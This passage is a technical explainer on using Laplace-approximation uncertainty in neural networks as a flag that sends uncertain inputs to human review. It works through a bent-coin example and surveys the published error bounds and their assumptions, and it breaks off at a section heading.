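# Laplace-approximation uncertainty in neural networks as a safety flag, and what its error guarantees cover

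## What the Laplace approximation computes and how it is used to flag inputs

The Laplace approximation replaces a complicated probability distribution with a Gaussian, or bell curve, that peaks in the same place and has the same curvature there. Machine-learning researchers use it to add a measure of uncertainty to a neural network after training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training picks one setting of the weights, and the trained network returns one answer per input, sometimes with high confidence even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. The Laplace approximation gives a range of plausible settings around the trained one, and an engineer can check whether they produce similar answers for a given input.

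Disagreement can serve as the uncertainty score in a safety flag, a rule that sends an input to a fallback, such as a human, when the score passes a threshold. For example, a flag on a network that looks for tumours in tissue slides might send a slide from an unfamiliar hospital to a pathologist.

### From training to a posterior

Take a network with weights θ and a training set D of labelled examples. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that the network with those weights gives to the labels in D. The prior, p(θ), is a distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before looking at the data, usually a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. Bayes' rule combines the two:

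p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Z, where Z = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data and the prior. A local peak of the posterior density is a mode, and the weights at the highest peak are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Ordinary training with weight decay already searches for the MAP estimate. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Weight decay adds a penalty of ‖θ‖²/2σ², which is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with variance σ². If L(θ) is the sum of the loss and the penalty, then exp(−L(θ)) is the posterior except for the constant Z, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux*. Training reduces L(θ), so it moves the weights towards a peak of the posterior.

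Z is hard to compute because it is an integral over every weight at once. With two weights, a computer can approximate it by evaluating the integrand at each point on a grid and adding up the values. *Bayesian Neural Networks*, an interactive tutorial, does this for the tiny network f(x) = w₁ tanh(w₂x). Ten grid points per weight means 100 evaluations for that network, but 10 to the power of a million for a network with a million weights. Some sampling methods, most notably Markov chain Monte Carlo, avoid computing Z, but Daxberger and colleagues describe them as notoriously demanding computationally, and in practice they need approximations of their own.

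### Fitting the Gaussian

Laplace's way round the integral is to look only at the neighbourhood of the peak. Call the MAP estimate θ̂. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point from its height, slope and curvature at that point:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ∇L(θ̂)ᵀ(θ − θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

Here ∇L is the vector of slopes and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. Because θ̂ minimises L, the slopes there are zero and the middle term drops out. Changing the sign and exponentiating gives

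p(θ | D) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂))

which is the formula for a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. That Gaussian is the Laplace approximation. The constant in front of a Gaussian has a known closed form, so the same step also yields an estimate of the missing integral, Z ≈ exp(−L(θ̂)) (2π)^(d/2) / √(det H) for a network with d weights. Researchers use this second result to choose the strength of the weight decay without setting aside validation data.

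Because its covariance is H⁻¹, the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply away from θ̂ and wide in directions where the loss is flat. With a Gaussian prior, H is the sum of a prior term, which contributes α = 1/σ² in every direction, and a data term. In a direction where the data contribute curvature λ, the standard deviation is 1/√(α + λ), which is 0.1 when α = 1 and λ = 99. If λ = 0, the data don't constrain the weights in that direction, and the Gaussian is as wide as the prior.

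This approach has two practical problems. First, H must be positive definite, meaning that L curves upward in every direction from θ̂, because otherwise H⁻¹ is not a covariance matrix. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) note in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* that an exact MAP estimate is hard to obtain in deep learning, and that some of the curvatures can be negative at a point that is only near a minimum. Second, H can be very large, with 10¹⁴ entries for a network with ten million weights. Practitioners therefore use approximations to H that are easier to compute, or treat only some of the weights as uncertain.

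A deeper difficulty is that the derivation does not bound the terms that the Taylor expansion leaves out. The expansion is accurate near θ̂, but much of the posterior may lie farther away, as a problem small enough to solve by hand shows.

### A worked example

A bent coin lands heads eight times and tails twice. Let x be the unknown probability of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The posterior is proportional to x⁸(1 − x)², which is the Beta(9,3) distribution, and its exact properties are in standard textbooks.

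The Laplace approximation uses the negative logarithm, L(x) = −8 log x − 2 log(1 − x). Its slope, −8/x + 2/(1 − x), is zero at the mode, x = 0.8. The second derivative, 8/x² + 2/(1 − x)², is 12.5 + 50 = 62.5 at that point. The Gaussian therefore has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1/√62.5, or about 0.126.

| | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.120 | 0.126 |
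| Probability that x is below 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Probability that x is above 1 | 0 | 0.06 |

The Gaussian's width is nearly right, but its centre is off by 0.05, and about 6% of its mass lies above 1, where the true posterior has none. Both errors arise because a Gaussian is symmetric about its peak, while the true posterior is skewed, with a long slope down towards 0 and a short drop towards 1.

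The total variation distance summarizes the whole mismatch as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. In the coin example, the event with the largest difference is "x is below 0.877", which has probability 0.856 under the exact posterior and 0.729 under the Gaussian, so the total variation distance is about 0.13. If the total variation distance between two distributions over a network's weights is at most 0.13, then averaging any class probability over each distribution gives results that differ by at most 0.13.

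What makes the example instructive is that Beta(9,3) is about as well behaved as a posterior gets. It is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density is a concave function: for any two points θ and θ′ and any t between 0 and 1,

log p(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) ≥ t log p(θ) + (1 − t) log p(θ′)

If the logarithm of the density is drawn as the height of a landscape, the density is log-concave when a straight tunnel between any two points on the surface always stays underground. A landscape with two summits fails this test because the line between them crosses open air above the valley. A single hill that flattens out into a long plain also fails, because a tunnel from the summit to a distant point on the plain would come out of the hillside. A log-concave density therefore has no separate peaks, but a density with one peak is not necessarily log-concave.

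A density is strongly log-concave if the curvature of its negative logarithm stays above some fixed positive number everywhere. Beta(9,3) meets this condition, which is stricter than log-concavity, because its curvature, 8/x² + 2/(1 − x)², never falls below about 34.6. The Laplace approximation to Beta(9,3) still has a visible error.

More data would shrink the error. With 80 heads and 20 tails, the mode is still 0.8, but the curvature is 625 and the standard deviation is 0.04. The exact mean is 0.794, so the Gaussian's mean is off by 0.006, and less than a millionth of the Gaussian's mass lies above 1. The approximation is accurate when there is enough data for the shape near the peak to dominate, which log-concavity alone does not guarantee.

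Statisticians like log-concavity partly because many operations preserve it. The survey *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) covers these results, including that products and marginals of log-concave densities are log-concave. A posterior is proportional to the product of a likelihood and a prior, so a log-concave likelihood with a Gaussian prior gives a log-concave posterior. The standard example is logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. In the two-weight network from the tutorial, however, flipping the signs of both w₁ and w₂ leaves f(x) = w₁ tanh(w₂x) unchanged, so a peak at (w₁, w₂) is matched by an equal peak at (−w₁, −w₂). Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input. Unless zero is itself the best fit, the posterior density is lower there than at the peaks, so the posterior is not log-concave.

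### From Laplace to deep learning

Pierre-Simon Laplace published the idea in 1774, in a memoir on inferring causes from observed results. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, considers it arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics before 1800. In the 1820 edition of *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, Laplace worked with the same posterior as in the coin example, with counts of boys and girls in place of heads and tails. The small town of Vitteaux had recorded 203 boys and 212 girls in five years, although boys generally outnumbered girls elsewhere. Using the Gaussian term of the expansion, Laplace found a probability of 0.33 that a birth there was still more likely to be a boy. For Paris, with 393,386 boys and 377,555 girls, Laplace asked whether the chance of a boy could be below one half. He used a different formula for this because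 one half was too far from the peak (some 18 standard deviations, in modern terms) for him to trust the expansion.

The physicist David MacKay brought the Laplace approximation to neural networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), which used it to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. A companion paper, *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), extended the method to classifiers and showed that "moderating" their outputs, or pulling probabilities towards the middle where the weights are uncertain, improved performance. Other methods later became more popular. Daxberger and colleagues suspect that people thought the Hessian took too much computation, the code was too hard to write and the results would be worse. That changed between 2018 and 2021. In 2018, Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and David Barber published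 a version that scaled to deep networks, using efficient curvature estimates from optimisation research, and several groups followed. *Laplace Redux* came with a software library for the neural network framework PyTorch, and Weber and colleagues have since written one for JAX, another such framework.

The Laplace approximation is appealing largely because it needs no retraining. Training has already found θ̂, so the only extra step is to compute and invert the curvature there. An engineer can do this to a network someone else trained and still use its original predictions. A deep ensemble, the best-known alternative, requires training several networks from scratch and running all of them on every input. If a company has already paid to train a large model, the difference in cost can determine whether it gets an uncertainty estimate at all.

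### From uncertain weights to a flag

A Gaussian over weights is of no use to a pathologist. Somebody has to turn it into uncertainty about the output for a particular input x, and there are two common ways of doing so. One is to draw a number of weight settings from the Gaussian, run the network once with each, and look at the collection of outputs. The other is to linearise the network, which means to pretend that its output changes in proportion to small changes in the weights:

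f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so the linearized output is Gaussian with mean f(x, θ̂) and variance J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ, which can be computed without sampling. The variance is large when the output for x depends heavily on directions in weight space that the training data constrained poorly. The method may therefore flag unfamiliar inputs, but it can miss those whose outputs depend only on well-constrained directions.

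The predictive distribution is the network's output averaged over the weights in the posterior or its approximation. For a two-class classifier, a simple formula called the probit approximation estimates this average. If the network's raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability, has mean m and variance s², the averaged probability is roughly the logistic function of m / √(1 + πs²/8). A mean score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 with zero variance and 0.81 with a variance of 16. The formula can only pull a probability towards one half, so in this two-class setting it never changes the preferred class.

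Engineers then reduce the predictive distribution to a single uncertainty score. The simplest choice is the probability of the most likely class, called the confidence, where a low value means the prediction is treated as uncertain. Another is the entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the classes, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. A third is the variance of the class probability across sampled weights.

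Variance can distinguish inputs that confidence and entropy cannot. Suppose every sampled network gives one slide a 0.5 probability of showing a tumour, while for another slide half the networks give 0.95 and half give 0.05. The averaged probability is 0.5 for both slides, so their confidence and entropy are the same, but the variance is zero for the first and about 0.2 for the second. The networks agree that the first slide is ambiguous, and the slide itself may be. They disagree about what the second slide shows, and more training data of the right kind would probably resolve the disagreement. A flag for unfamiliar inputs would ideally respond to the second kind of uncertainty, while a flag for likely mistakes should respond to both.

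Finally, the system compares each input's score with a threshold, flags the inputs on the uncertain side, and acts on the rest. Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. The Laplace approximation doesn't determine where to set it, since that depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how many flagged inputs human reviewers can handle.

### Measuring how well a flag works

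Most tests of such flags mix ordinary test data with out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, and measure how well the uncertainty score separates the two. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input is scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

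The AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed flag uses only one, so the false-positive rate at 95% detection is closer to practice. This is the share of ordinary inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-distribution inputs. (Some papers instead fix the share of ordinary inputs accepted at 95%, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.) The human reviewer's workload can be heavier than this rate suggests. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are out-of-distribution and the false-positive rate is 20%, the flag sends the reviewer 95 of those 100 along with 1,980 ordinary inputs, so fewer than one in twenty flagged inputs need attention.

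The miss rate, the share of inputs that should have been flagged but were not, matters most for safety. It is 5% in the example, but it depends on which inputs "should have been flagged". These could be inputs from a different source or inputs on which the network is wrong. The two groups differ because a network can be right about a strange input and wrong about an ordinary one.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right on about 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Good calibration does not make confidence a good flag. A classifier that is right on 90% of inputs and reports a confidence of 0.9 on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence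 is useless for deciding which inputs to send to a human.

Anyone relying on a Laplace-based flag therefore needs to know whether there is a proof that the Gaussian is close to the true posterior of a neural network, with an error that can be computed for a network of realistic size. They also need to know whether such a proof would keep the flag's miss rate low on the inputs that matter. The proof alone would not ensure this, because total variation distance compares two distributions over weights, while the miss rate depends on which inputs turn up after deployment and on whether even the exact posterior would be uncertain about them.

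## What the error guarantees prove and what they assume

The classical justification for the Laplace approximation is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Dehaene (2019), in *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, traces it from an intuition of Laplace's, through statements by Sergei Bernstein in 1911 and Richard von Mises in 1931, to a rigorous proof by Joseph Doob in 1949. If the number of weights d stays fixed while the number of training examples n grows without limit, then under the theorem's conditions the total variation distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation goes to zero, typically in proportion to 1/√n.

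Those conditions are mild for the models statisticians had in mind. There has to be a single best parameter value, whose predictions come closest to the process that generated the data, but the model doesn't have to be correct. The prior has to put some probability near that value, and the posterior has to concentrate around it as data accumulate. The expected loss also has to be smooth enough near that value and curve upwards from it in every direction.

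An engineer with one trained model can do very little with this theorem, because it gives the rate at which the error shrinks but not the constant, which depends on quantities that nobody can observe. Errors of 100/√n and 0.1/√n both shrink at the promised rate, but at n = 10,000 the first is 1, which gives no information, and the second is 0.001. Dehaene also objects that the theorem is a probability statement about data sets drawn at random, so it covers the typical posterior and not the posterior for the data in hand. It also does not account for the prior, although a strong Gaussian prior can make a posterior nearly Gaussian with hardly any data.

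Some later versions of the theorem hold for finite n. However, in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2025) point out that computing the error bounds requires the true parameter, which the analyst is trying to estimate. A certificate for one fitted model must be computable from the data, the prior and the trained weights.

### Bounds that assume log-concavity

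The hard part of producing such a number is bounding the posterior's tail probability, far from the MAP estimate θ̂. If the posterior is log-concave, information about it near θ̂ is enough to compute this bound.

Suppose the negative log posterior L for a single weight has curvature 100 around its minimum, so that the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1. At a distance of 0.5 from the minimum, L has risen by ½ × 100 × 0.25 = 12.5, an average slope of 25. If the posterior is log-concave, then L is convex, so its slope beyond that point is at least 25. The posterior density therefore falls at least exponentially from there, and the region beyond 0.5 contains about a millionth of the total probability. Without convexity, L could turn down again at 0.6 and reach a second minimum just as deep, which no measurement within 0.5 of θ̂ would reveal.

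Strong log-concavity gives even thinner tails. If the curvature is at least m everywhere, then L(θ) ≥ L(θ̂) + ½m‖θ − θ̂‖², so the density falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's.

Several computable or nearly computable bounds rest on this argument. Huggins and colleagues (2018), whose work Kasprzak and colleagues summarise, assumed strong log-concavity and derived a computable bound on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound for posteriors that are log-concave but not strongly so cannot be computed in practice from finite data.

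Dehaene assumed strict log-concavity and worked with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(g/f) over draws from the Gaussian g, where f is the posterior. This controls the total variation distance through Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2. The resulting bound grows with d³, and its smaller terms appear only as orders of magnitude, so it is not quite a certificate. The approximation that comes out of it is more practical:

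KL(g, f) ≈ ½ Var(log f − log g), with the variance over weights drawn from g

An engineer can approximate the divergence by drawing a few hundred weight settings from the Gaussian, computing the actual loss and its quadratic approximation at each, and taking half the variance of the difference. The unknown constant Z doesn't affect the result, because adding a constant doesn't change the variance. In Dehaene's tests on logistic classification, such approximations tracked the true divergence well.

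But the missing constant also makes the check unsafe without log-concavity. If the posterior consists of two identical Gaussian peaks far apart, each with half the probability, its density around θ̂ is half that of the Gaussian approximation. The log difference is therefore constant and its variance is zero, which looks like a perfect fit, even though the total variation distance is one half.

Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, bounded the total variation distance directly, assuming a concave log-likelihood and a Gaussian prior. Under a smoothness condition near the peak, the bound is

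TV ≤ 2c₃ √((p_G + 1)³ / n) + 4e⁻ˣ

Here c₃ measures how large the third derivatives are relative to the curvature. The user chooses x, and a larger x shrinks the last term but widens the region in which the smoothness condition has to hold. The interesting quantity is p_G, the effective dimension, which replaces the number of weights. If the prior contributes curvature α in every direction and the data contribute λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

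p_G = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

A direction that the data pin down adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension, and a direction that only the prior constrains adds nearly 0. Suppose α = 1 and a model with 1,000 weights has ten directions with λ = 99 and 990 with λ = 0.01. Its effective dimension is about 20. But as Kasprzak and colleagues note, if the prior stays the same while data accumulate, the effective dimension rises back towards d.

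Spokoiny remarks that global strong concavity appears unrealistic for deep neural networks, and relaxes it only for one type of inverse problem in which a good starting guess is available. According to Katsevich's *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (2023), Helin and Kretschmann (2022) did not require the negative log posterior to be convex, and instead assumed that it grows at least quadratically with distance from its minimum. The surface can then have bumps and dips, as long as it stays above a quadratic centered at that minimum. They still needed a limit on the third derivatives over the whole space, and their error bound scales as √(d³/n).

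### A bound without global log-concavity

The Laplace approximation can have a computable guarantee even when the posterior is not log-concave, though people still repeat that log-concavity is required. Kasprzak and colleagues showed this in a paper first circulated in 2022. They assume strong log-concavity only inside a ball around θ̂ and control everything outside it by comparing likelihoods directly.

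Their bound involves two peaks: θ̂ and the maximum-likelihood weights θ_ML, which maximise the likelihood without the prior. The Hessian at θ̂ divided by n, or H/n, is the average curvature per training example, m is its smallest eigenvalue, and T is the trace of its inverse, so that T/n is the sum of the Gaussian's variances over all the weights. The user picks a radius r for the ball around θ̂, and a similar one for θ_ML. In plain words, the six assumptions are these:

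1. The likelihood has a unique maximum, and near it the third derivatives of the log-likelihood, divided by n, stay below a known constant.
2. The prior density stays above some positive number near θ_ML.
3. The posterior has a unique maximum, and within distance r of it the third derivatives of the log posterior, divided by n, stay below a known constant M.
4. There is enough data for the chosen radius: √(T/n), which is roughly how far a draw from the Gaussian lands from θ̂, is smaller than r, and so is the distance between θ̂ and θ_ML. A similar condition applies to the ball around θ_ML.
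5. The smallest curvature is large enough for the chosen radius: m > rM.
6. Outside the ball, the log-likelihood per example is lower than its maximum by at least some κ > 0. (Strictly, this ball has its centre at θ_ML, and its radius is r minus the distance between the two peaks.)

The condition m > rM ensures that the posterior is log-concave throughout the ball. M bounds the third derivative, which is the rate at which curvature changes, so moving a distance r from θ̂ can reduce the curvature by at most rM. The negative log posterior therefore has curvature of at least m − rM in every direction throughout the ball.

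Outside the ball, the posterior can have almost any shape, including plateaus, valleys and other peaks, provided that every set of weights there fits the training data worse by at least κ per example. This assumption is much weaker than log-concavity, but it still covers the whole of weight space. It fails if a second peak outside the ball is equally good, as with the mirrored pair in the two-weight network.

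Kasprzak and colleagues prove that two large families of models meet all six conditions once n is large enough. These are exponential families, which include most textbook distributions, and generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. Both proofs assume regularity conditions, including that different parameters give different predictions. Neural networks generally belong to neither family, so the six conditions need to be checked separately for them.

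Under the six assumptions, the paper's Theorem 17 gives

TV ≤ √3 T M / (4 √(n (m − rM)(1 − D))) + 2D + A n^(d/2) e^(−nκ)

where D = exp(−½ m (r√n − √T)²). The factor A is 2B √(det K) / ((2π)^(d/2) (1 − D′)). In it, B is an upper limit on one over the prior density near θ_ML, and K is the likelihood's per-example Hessian at θ_ML with a small constant added to its diagonal. D′ is the counterpart of D for the ball around θ_ML.

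The term with M in the numerator is the local error, which measures how far the posterior inside the ball departs from a Gaussian shape. It is zero if the third derivatives vanish, and it shrinks as 1/√n. The term 2D accounts for the part of the Gaussian that lies outside the ball, and it quickly becomes negligible once the ball is several standard deviations wide.

The last term covers the posterior's own mass outside the ball, and it drops sharply once n is large enough. With d = 5 and κ = 0.01, the product n^(d/2) e^(−nκ) is about 1,400 at n = 1,000 and less than 0.0001 at n = 3,000. Since a total variation distance cannot exceed 1, the bound goes from uninformative to useful within that range. The change happens roughly where nκ starts to exceed (d/2) log n, so a model with more parameters needs more data or a larger gap.

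The bent coin from the worked example shows how conservative the theorem can be. The prior is uniform and 80% of the tosses are heads, so both peaks are at 0.8 and m is 6.25 for any number of tosses. The curvature changes so fast near 0.8 that m > rM holds only for r below about 0.052, while the condition on the amount of data requires r above 0.4/√n. No r satisfies both conditions until there are about 60 tosses, so the theorem gives no bound for the original ten. At 1,000 tosses, the best r gives a bound of about 0.4, while the true distance is about 0.013. At 10,000 tosses, the bound is about 0.02 and the true distance is about 0.004.

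Even a loose bound is useful if it is small. Kasprzak and colleagues explain that when the bound is 0.02, any region containing 97% of the Gaussian is certain to contain at least 95% of the posterior.

### How the proof works

The proof treats the inside and the outside of the ball separately. Inside, it compares the slopes of the log densities of the posterior and the Gaussian, where the unknown Z drops out because it only adds a constant to the log density. The two log densities have the same slope and curvature at θ̂, so their slopes differ only through the third derivatives. Averaging the squared difference in slopes over the Gaussian gives the Fisher divergence, which Kasprzak and colleagues show is at most 3T²M²/4n, apart from a small correction for cutting the distributions off at the edge of the ball.

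Similar slopes do not by themselves mean similar distributions. In the example of the two distant peaks, the slopes around θ̂ match perfectly and half the probability is still missing. The log-Sobolev inequality closes this loophole for a distribution that is strongly log-concave, with curvature at least c:

KL ≤ Fisher divergence / 2c

Inside the ball, c is m − rM. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance in terms of the KL divergence, and combining the steps gives √3 T M / (4√(n(m − rM))), which is the local error term without its correction factor. Kasprzak and colleagues chose to take all the averages over the Gaussian because averages over the posterior are often intractable, which would make the bound useless in practice.

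The argument for the region outside the peak is cruder. Every point there has a likelihood at most e^(−nκ) times the maximum, and the prior integrates to 1, so the unnormalised posterior mass there is at most e^(−nκ) times the maximum likelihood. The region's posterior probability is this mass divided by the total mass, most of which is in the peak. As data accumulate, the peak narrows in every direction and its volume shrinks as n^(−d/2), so the division introduces a factor of n^(d/2).

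Two distributions with a small total variation distance can still have very different means. Moving a thousandth of the probability a million units changes the total variation distance by at most 0.001 but shifts the mean by 1,000. Kasprzak and colleagues therefore also bound the error in the covariance and the Wasserstein distance, which controls the error in the mean. These bounds require the same six assumptions and a prior with finite mean and variance.

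### Computed examples

The paper computes its bounds for models where the answer can be checked, either exactly or with long sampling runs. None of these models has a strongly log-concave posterior.

| Model | Parameters | Posterior | Sample size at which the bounds come close to the true errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson likelihood, gamma prior, data from an exponential distribution | 1 | Log-concave, but not strongly | Above about 250 |
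| Weibull likelihood, inverse-gamma prior | 1 | Not log-concave, heavy tails | Low thousands |
| Logistic regression, Student's t prior | 5 | Not log-concave near the centre | About 10,000 |

The bounds apply to errors in the posterior mean and covariance. They still hold in the Poisson case, where the model is deliberately wrong because real models usually are.

Logistic regression is the case closest to machine learning. Its posterior is log-concave with a Gaussian prior but not with a Student's t prior, which has heavier tails. Kasprzak and colleagues used the Student's t prior, simulated data with five inputs, and compared their bounds with the output of a standard sampler. The bounds were tight above about 10,000 examples, which is a lot for five parameters. Below that, they could still be computed but were in places too loose to be useful.

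The paper attributes the looseness of the bounds to how its assumptions depend on one another. If the smallest curvature m is very small, the condition m > rM requires a small radius r. Weights just outside such a small ball fit the data almost as well as the best ones, so κ is tiny, and the term n^(d/2) e^(−nκ) stays large until n is large. The paper also hypothesizes that the bounds are worse when the curvature differs a lot between directions, but its experiments gave no clear answer.

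The bound is loose partly because it depends on the choice of coordinates. Stretching or rotating the parameters so that H/n becomes the identity matrix changes the bound but not the true total variation distance. Kasprzak and colleagues credit Katsevich with this observation and conjecture that such a transformation would often tighten the bound at smaller sample sizes, but they did not work it out.

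The other obstacle is computing time. The constant M is the largest value of the third derivative anywhere in the ball, in any direction, and finding it is a global optimisation problem. On a 16-core laptop, computing the bounds at 51 sample sizes took about 1.5 minutes for one parameter, 10 minutes for five, 36 minutes for seven and 147 minutes for nine. If the time kept growing fourfold with every two extra parameters, 29 parameters would take nearly 300 years. A better optimiser would presumably help, but the method is still far from practical for neural networks.

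Computing M faster can also make the result less rigorous. A fine grid search with a limit on the fourth derivative gives a value of M that is guaranteed to be large enough. A faster optimiser can stop short of the true maximum, in which case its result is not an upper bound. The logistic regression results use a general-purpose global optimiser, so they are more useful as evidence of how the bounds behave than as guaranteed bounds.

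### How much data a given dimension requires

The bounds of Dehaene and of Helin and Kretschmann become small only when the number of examples, n, is much larger than d³, where d is the number of parameters. In the bound from Kasprzak and colleagues, the local error is proportional to T, which grows like d if the data constrain every direction about equally well. The error then scales as d/√n, so n only has to be much larger than d². For 100 parameters, this means n must be much larger than ten thousand rather than a million, leaving aside factors that depend on the model.

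Katsevich's *Tight Bounds* showed that, in general, the bar cannot go any lower. The method is to split the error into a main part and a remainder:

TV = E + remainder, where E = (1/12) × the average of |∇³L(θ̂)[u, u, u]|

Here u is a random draw from the Laplace approximation, measured from its centre, and the bracket is the third derivative of L in the direction of u, multiplied by the cube of u's length. Again leaving aside model factors, E is at most of order d/√n and the remainder is at most of order d²/n, so E usually dominates the remainder when d/√n is small.

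For the bent coin, the third derivative of the negative log posterior at 0.8 is 468.75, and the formula gives E = 0.126. The exact distance is 0.127, so the main part accounts for nearly all of the error even with only ten tosses.

Katsevich proved that d² is necessary by showing that E is as large as d/√n in a logistic regression model with Gaussian inputs. The proof covers an idealised posterior that replaces the log-likelihood with its average over possible data sets. For ordinary data sets, the evidence is numerical. Katsevich let n grow as d^2.5 and computed E for 20 simulated data sets at each size. If E scales as d/√n, a plot of log E against log d should have a slope of −0.25, and the fitted slope was −0.28.

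"In general" here means that no theorem can guarantee accuracy for all such models when n is only comparable to d². The approximation can still be more accurate for an individual model. For example, in linear regression with Gaussian noise of known size and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, so the Laplace approximation has no error in any dimension. The error can also be larger. A companion paper, *The Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023), analyses a multinomial model in which the error is d/√n times a factor that is at least 1 and can grow with d.

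The same split suggests a check that needs less computation than the one Kasprzak and colleagues use. E is an average over Gaussian draws, so sampling can estimate it without a search for a worst-case direction. On its own, E is a heuristic, because a guaranteed interval also requires a bound on the remainder, which brings back the difficult optimisation. Like Dehaene's variance, E depends only on derivatives at θ̂, so it can't detect a distant second peak. Katsevich excludes such peaks by assumption. The companion paper doesn't require convexity, but it does require the negative log posterior to rise at least in proportion to distance outside a neighbourhood of θ̂.

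E comes from the posterior's skew, and Katsevich uses the third derivatives to correct for it. For the coin, the correction moves the estimated mean from 0.80 to 0.74, close to the exact mean of 0.75. The correction does not change estimates of quantities that are symmetric about the peak, because the skew errors on the two sides cancel. This is why the coin's standard deviation was nearly right before the correction, even though its mean was clearly off.

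### Effective dimension without convexity

By 2025 there were several bounds of similar form that nobody could easily rank. Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025), in *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, showed that they are versions of a single inequality. Its user chooses a region U around θ̂ and a matrix W that sets the units of length in each direction of weight space, scaled so that W² is as large as it can be without exceeding H in any direction. Then

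TV ≤ τ(W) p(W) + P(outside U) + G(outside U)

where P and G are the probabilities that the posterior and the Gaussian give to the weights outside the region. The factor τ(W) measures how fast the Hessian changes inside U, in the units that W sets, and typically shrinks as 1/√n. The factor p(W) = tr(H⁻¹W²) is an effective dimension that lies between 1 and d. Up to model factors, the product is small when n is much larger than p(W)², so this result combines Spokoiny's effective dimension with the better exponent.

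If W is small in directions that the data barely constrain, those directions add little to p(W), but changes in the Hessian along them count for more, which raises τ(W). Setting W² = H gives p(W) = d and recovers one of Katsevich's bounds. Setting W to a multiple of the identity matrix recovers the local part of the bound from Kasprzak and colleagues. Neither choice is always better, and the user can choose a W in between.

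Katsevich and Spokoiny tried this on an inverse problem, recovering a signal from blurred and noisy measurements. The best W gave a bound an order of magnitude smaller than the earlier ones. With enough blurring and a strong enough prior, this bound did not depend on the number of parameters. Although the example had a convex negative log-likelihood and a prior designed to suppress fine detail, they still had to add an assumption about the blurring to make τ(W) tractable.

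The general inequality does not require strong convexity. It assumes smoothness, a unique peak with a positive definite Hessian, a Hessian that changes by no more than a set amount within U, and a U that holds at least half of the Gaussian's probability mass. These conditions alone do not guarantee a small error, because P(outside U) is also on the right-hand side. Information about the neighbourhood of θ̂ cannot by itself show that this probability is small, so anyone using the bound needs a further argument, such as one based on convexity, the likelihood gap κ or a growth condition like Katsevich's.

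The table compares the results. The data column omits factors that depend on the model, and TV stands for total variation distance.

| Result | Log-concave posterior? | What controls the tails | What it bounds | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein–von Mises theorem | Not required | Posterior concentrates as n grows | TV, in the limit only | d fixed, n → ∞ |
| Huggins and colleagues | Strongly, everywhere, for the computable version | Log-concavity | Wasserstein distance | — |
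| Dehaene | Strictly, everywhere | Log-concavity | KL divergence, and so TV | n ≫ d³ |
| Spokoiny | Strongly, everywhere | Concave log-likelihood and Gaussian prior | TV | n ≫ p_G³ |
| Helin and Kretschmann | Not required | At least quadratic growth | TV | n ≫ d³ |
| Kasprzak and colleagues | Strongly, but only inside a ball around θ̂ | Likelihood gap κ outside the ball | TV, Wasserstein distance, covariance error | n ≫ d² for TV |
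| Katsevich | Not required | At least linear growth | TV, as a main part plus a remainder | n ≫ d², necessary in general |
| Katsevich and Spokoiny | Not required | The user has to bound them separately | TV | n ≫ p(W)² |

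## Whether neural network posteriors meet the conditions

The newer bounds don't require log-concavity, but they still require a single dominant peak, positive curvature at that peak, a smooth loss and a lot of data relative to the dimension. The posterior over all the weights of a typical neural network meets none of these four conditions. Some of these failures affect only the weights and not the predictions, so they don't harm a safety flag, but others can cause the flag to miss a dangerous input.

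### Equivalent peaks

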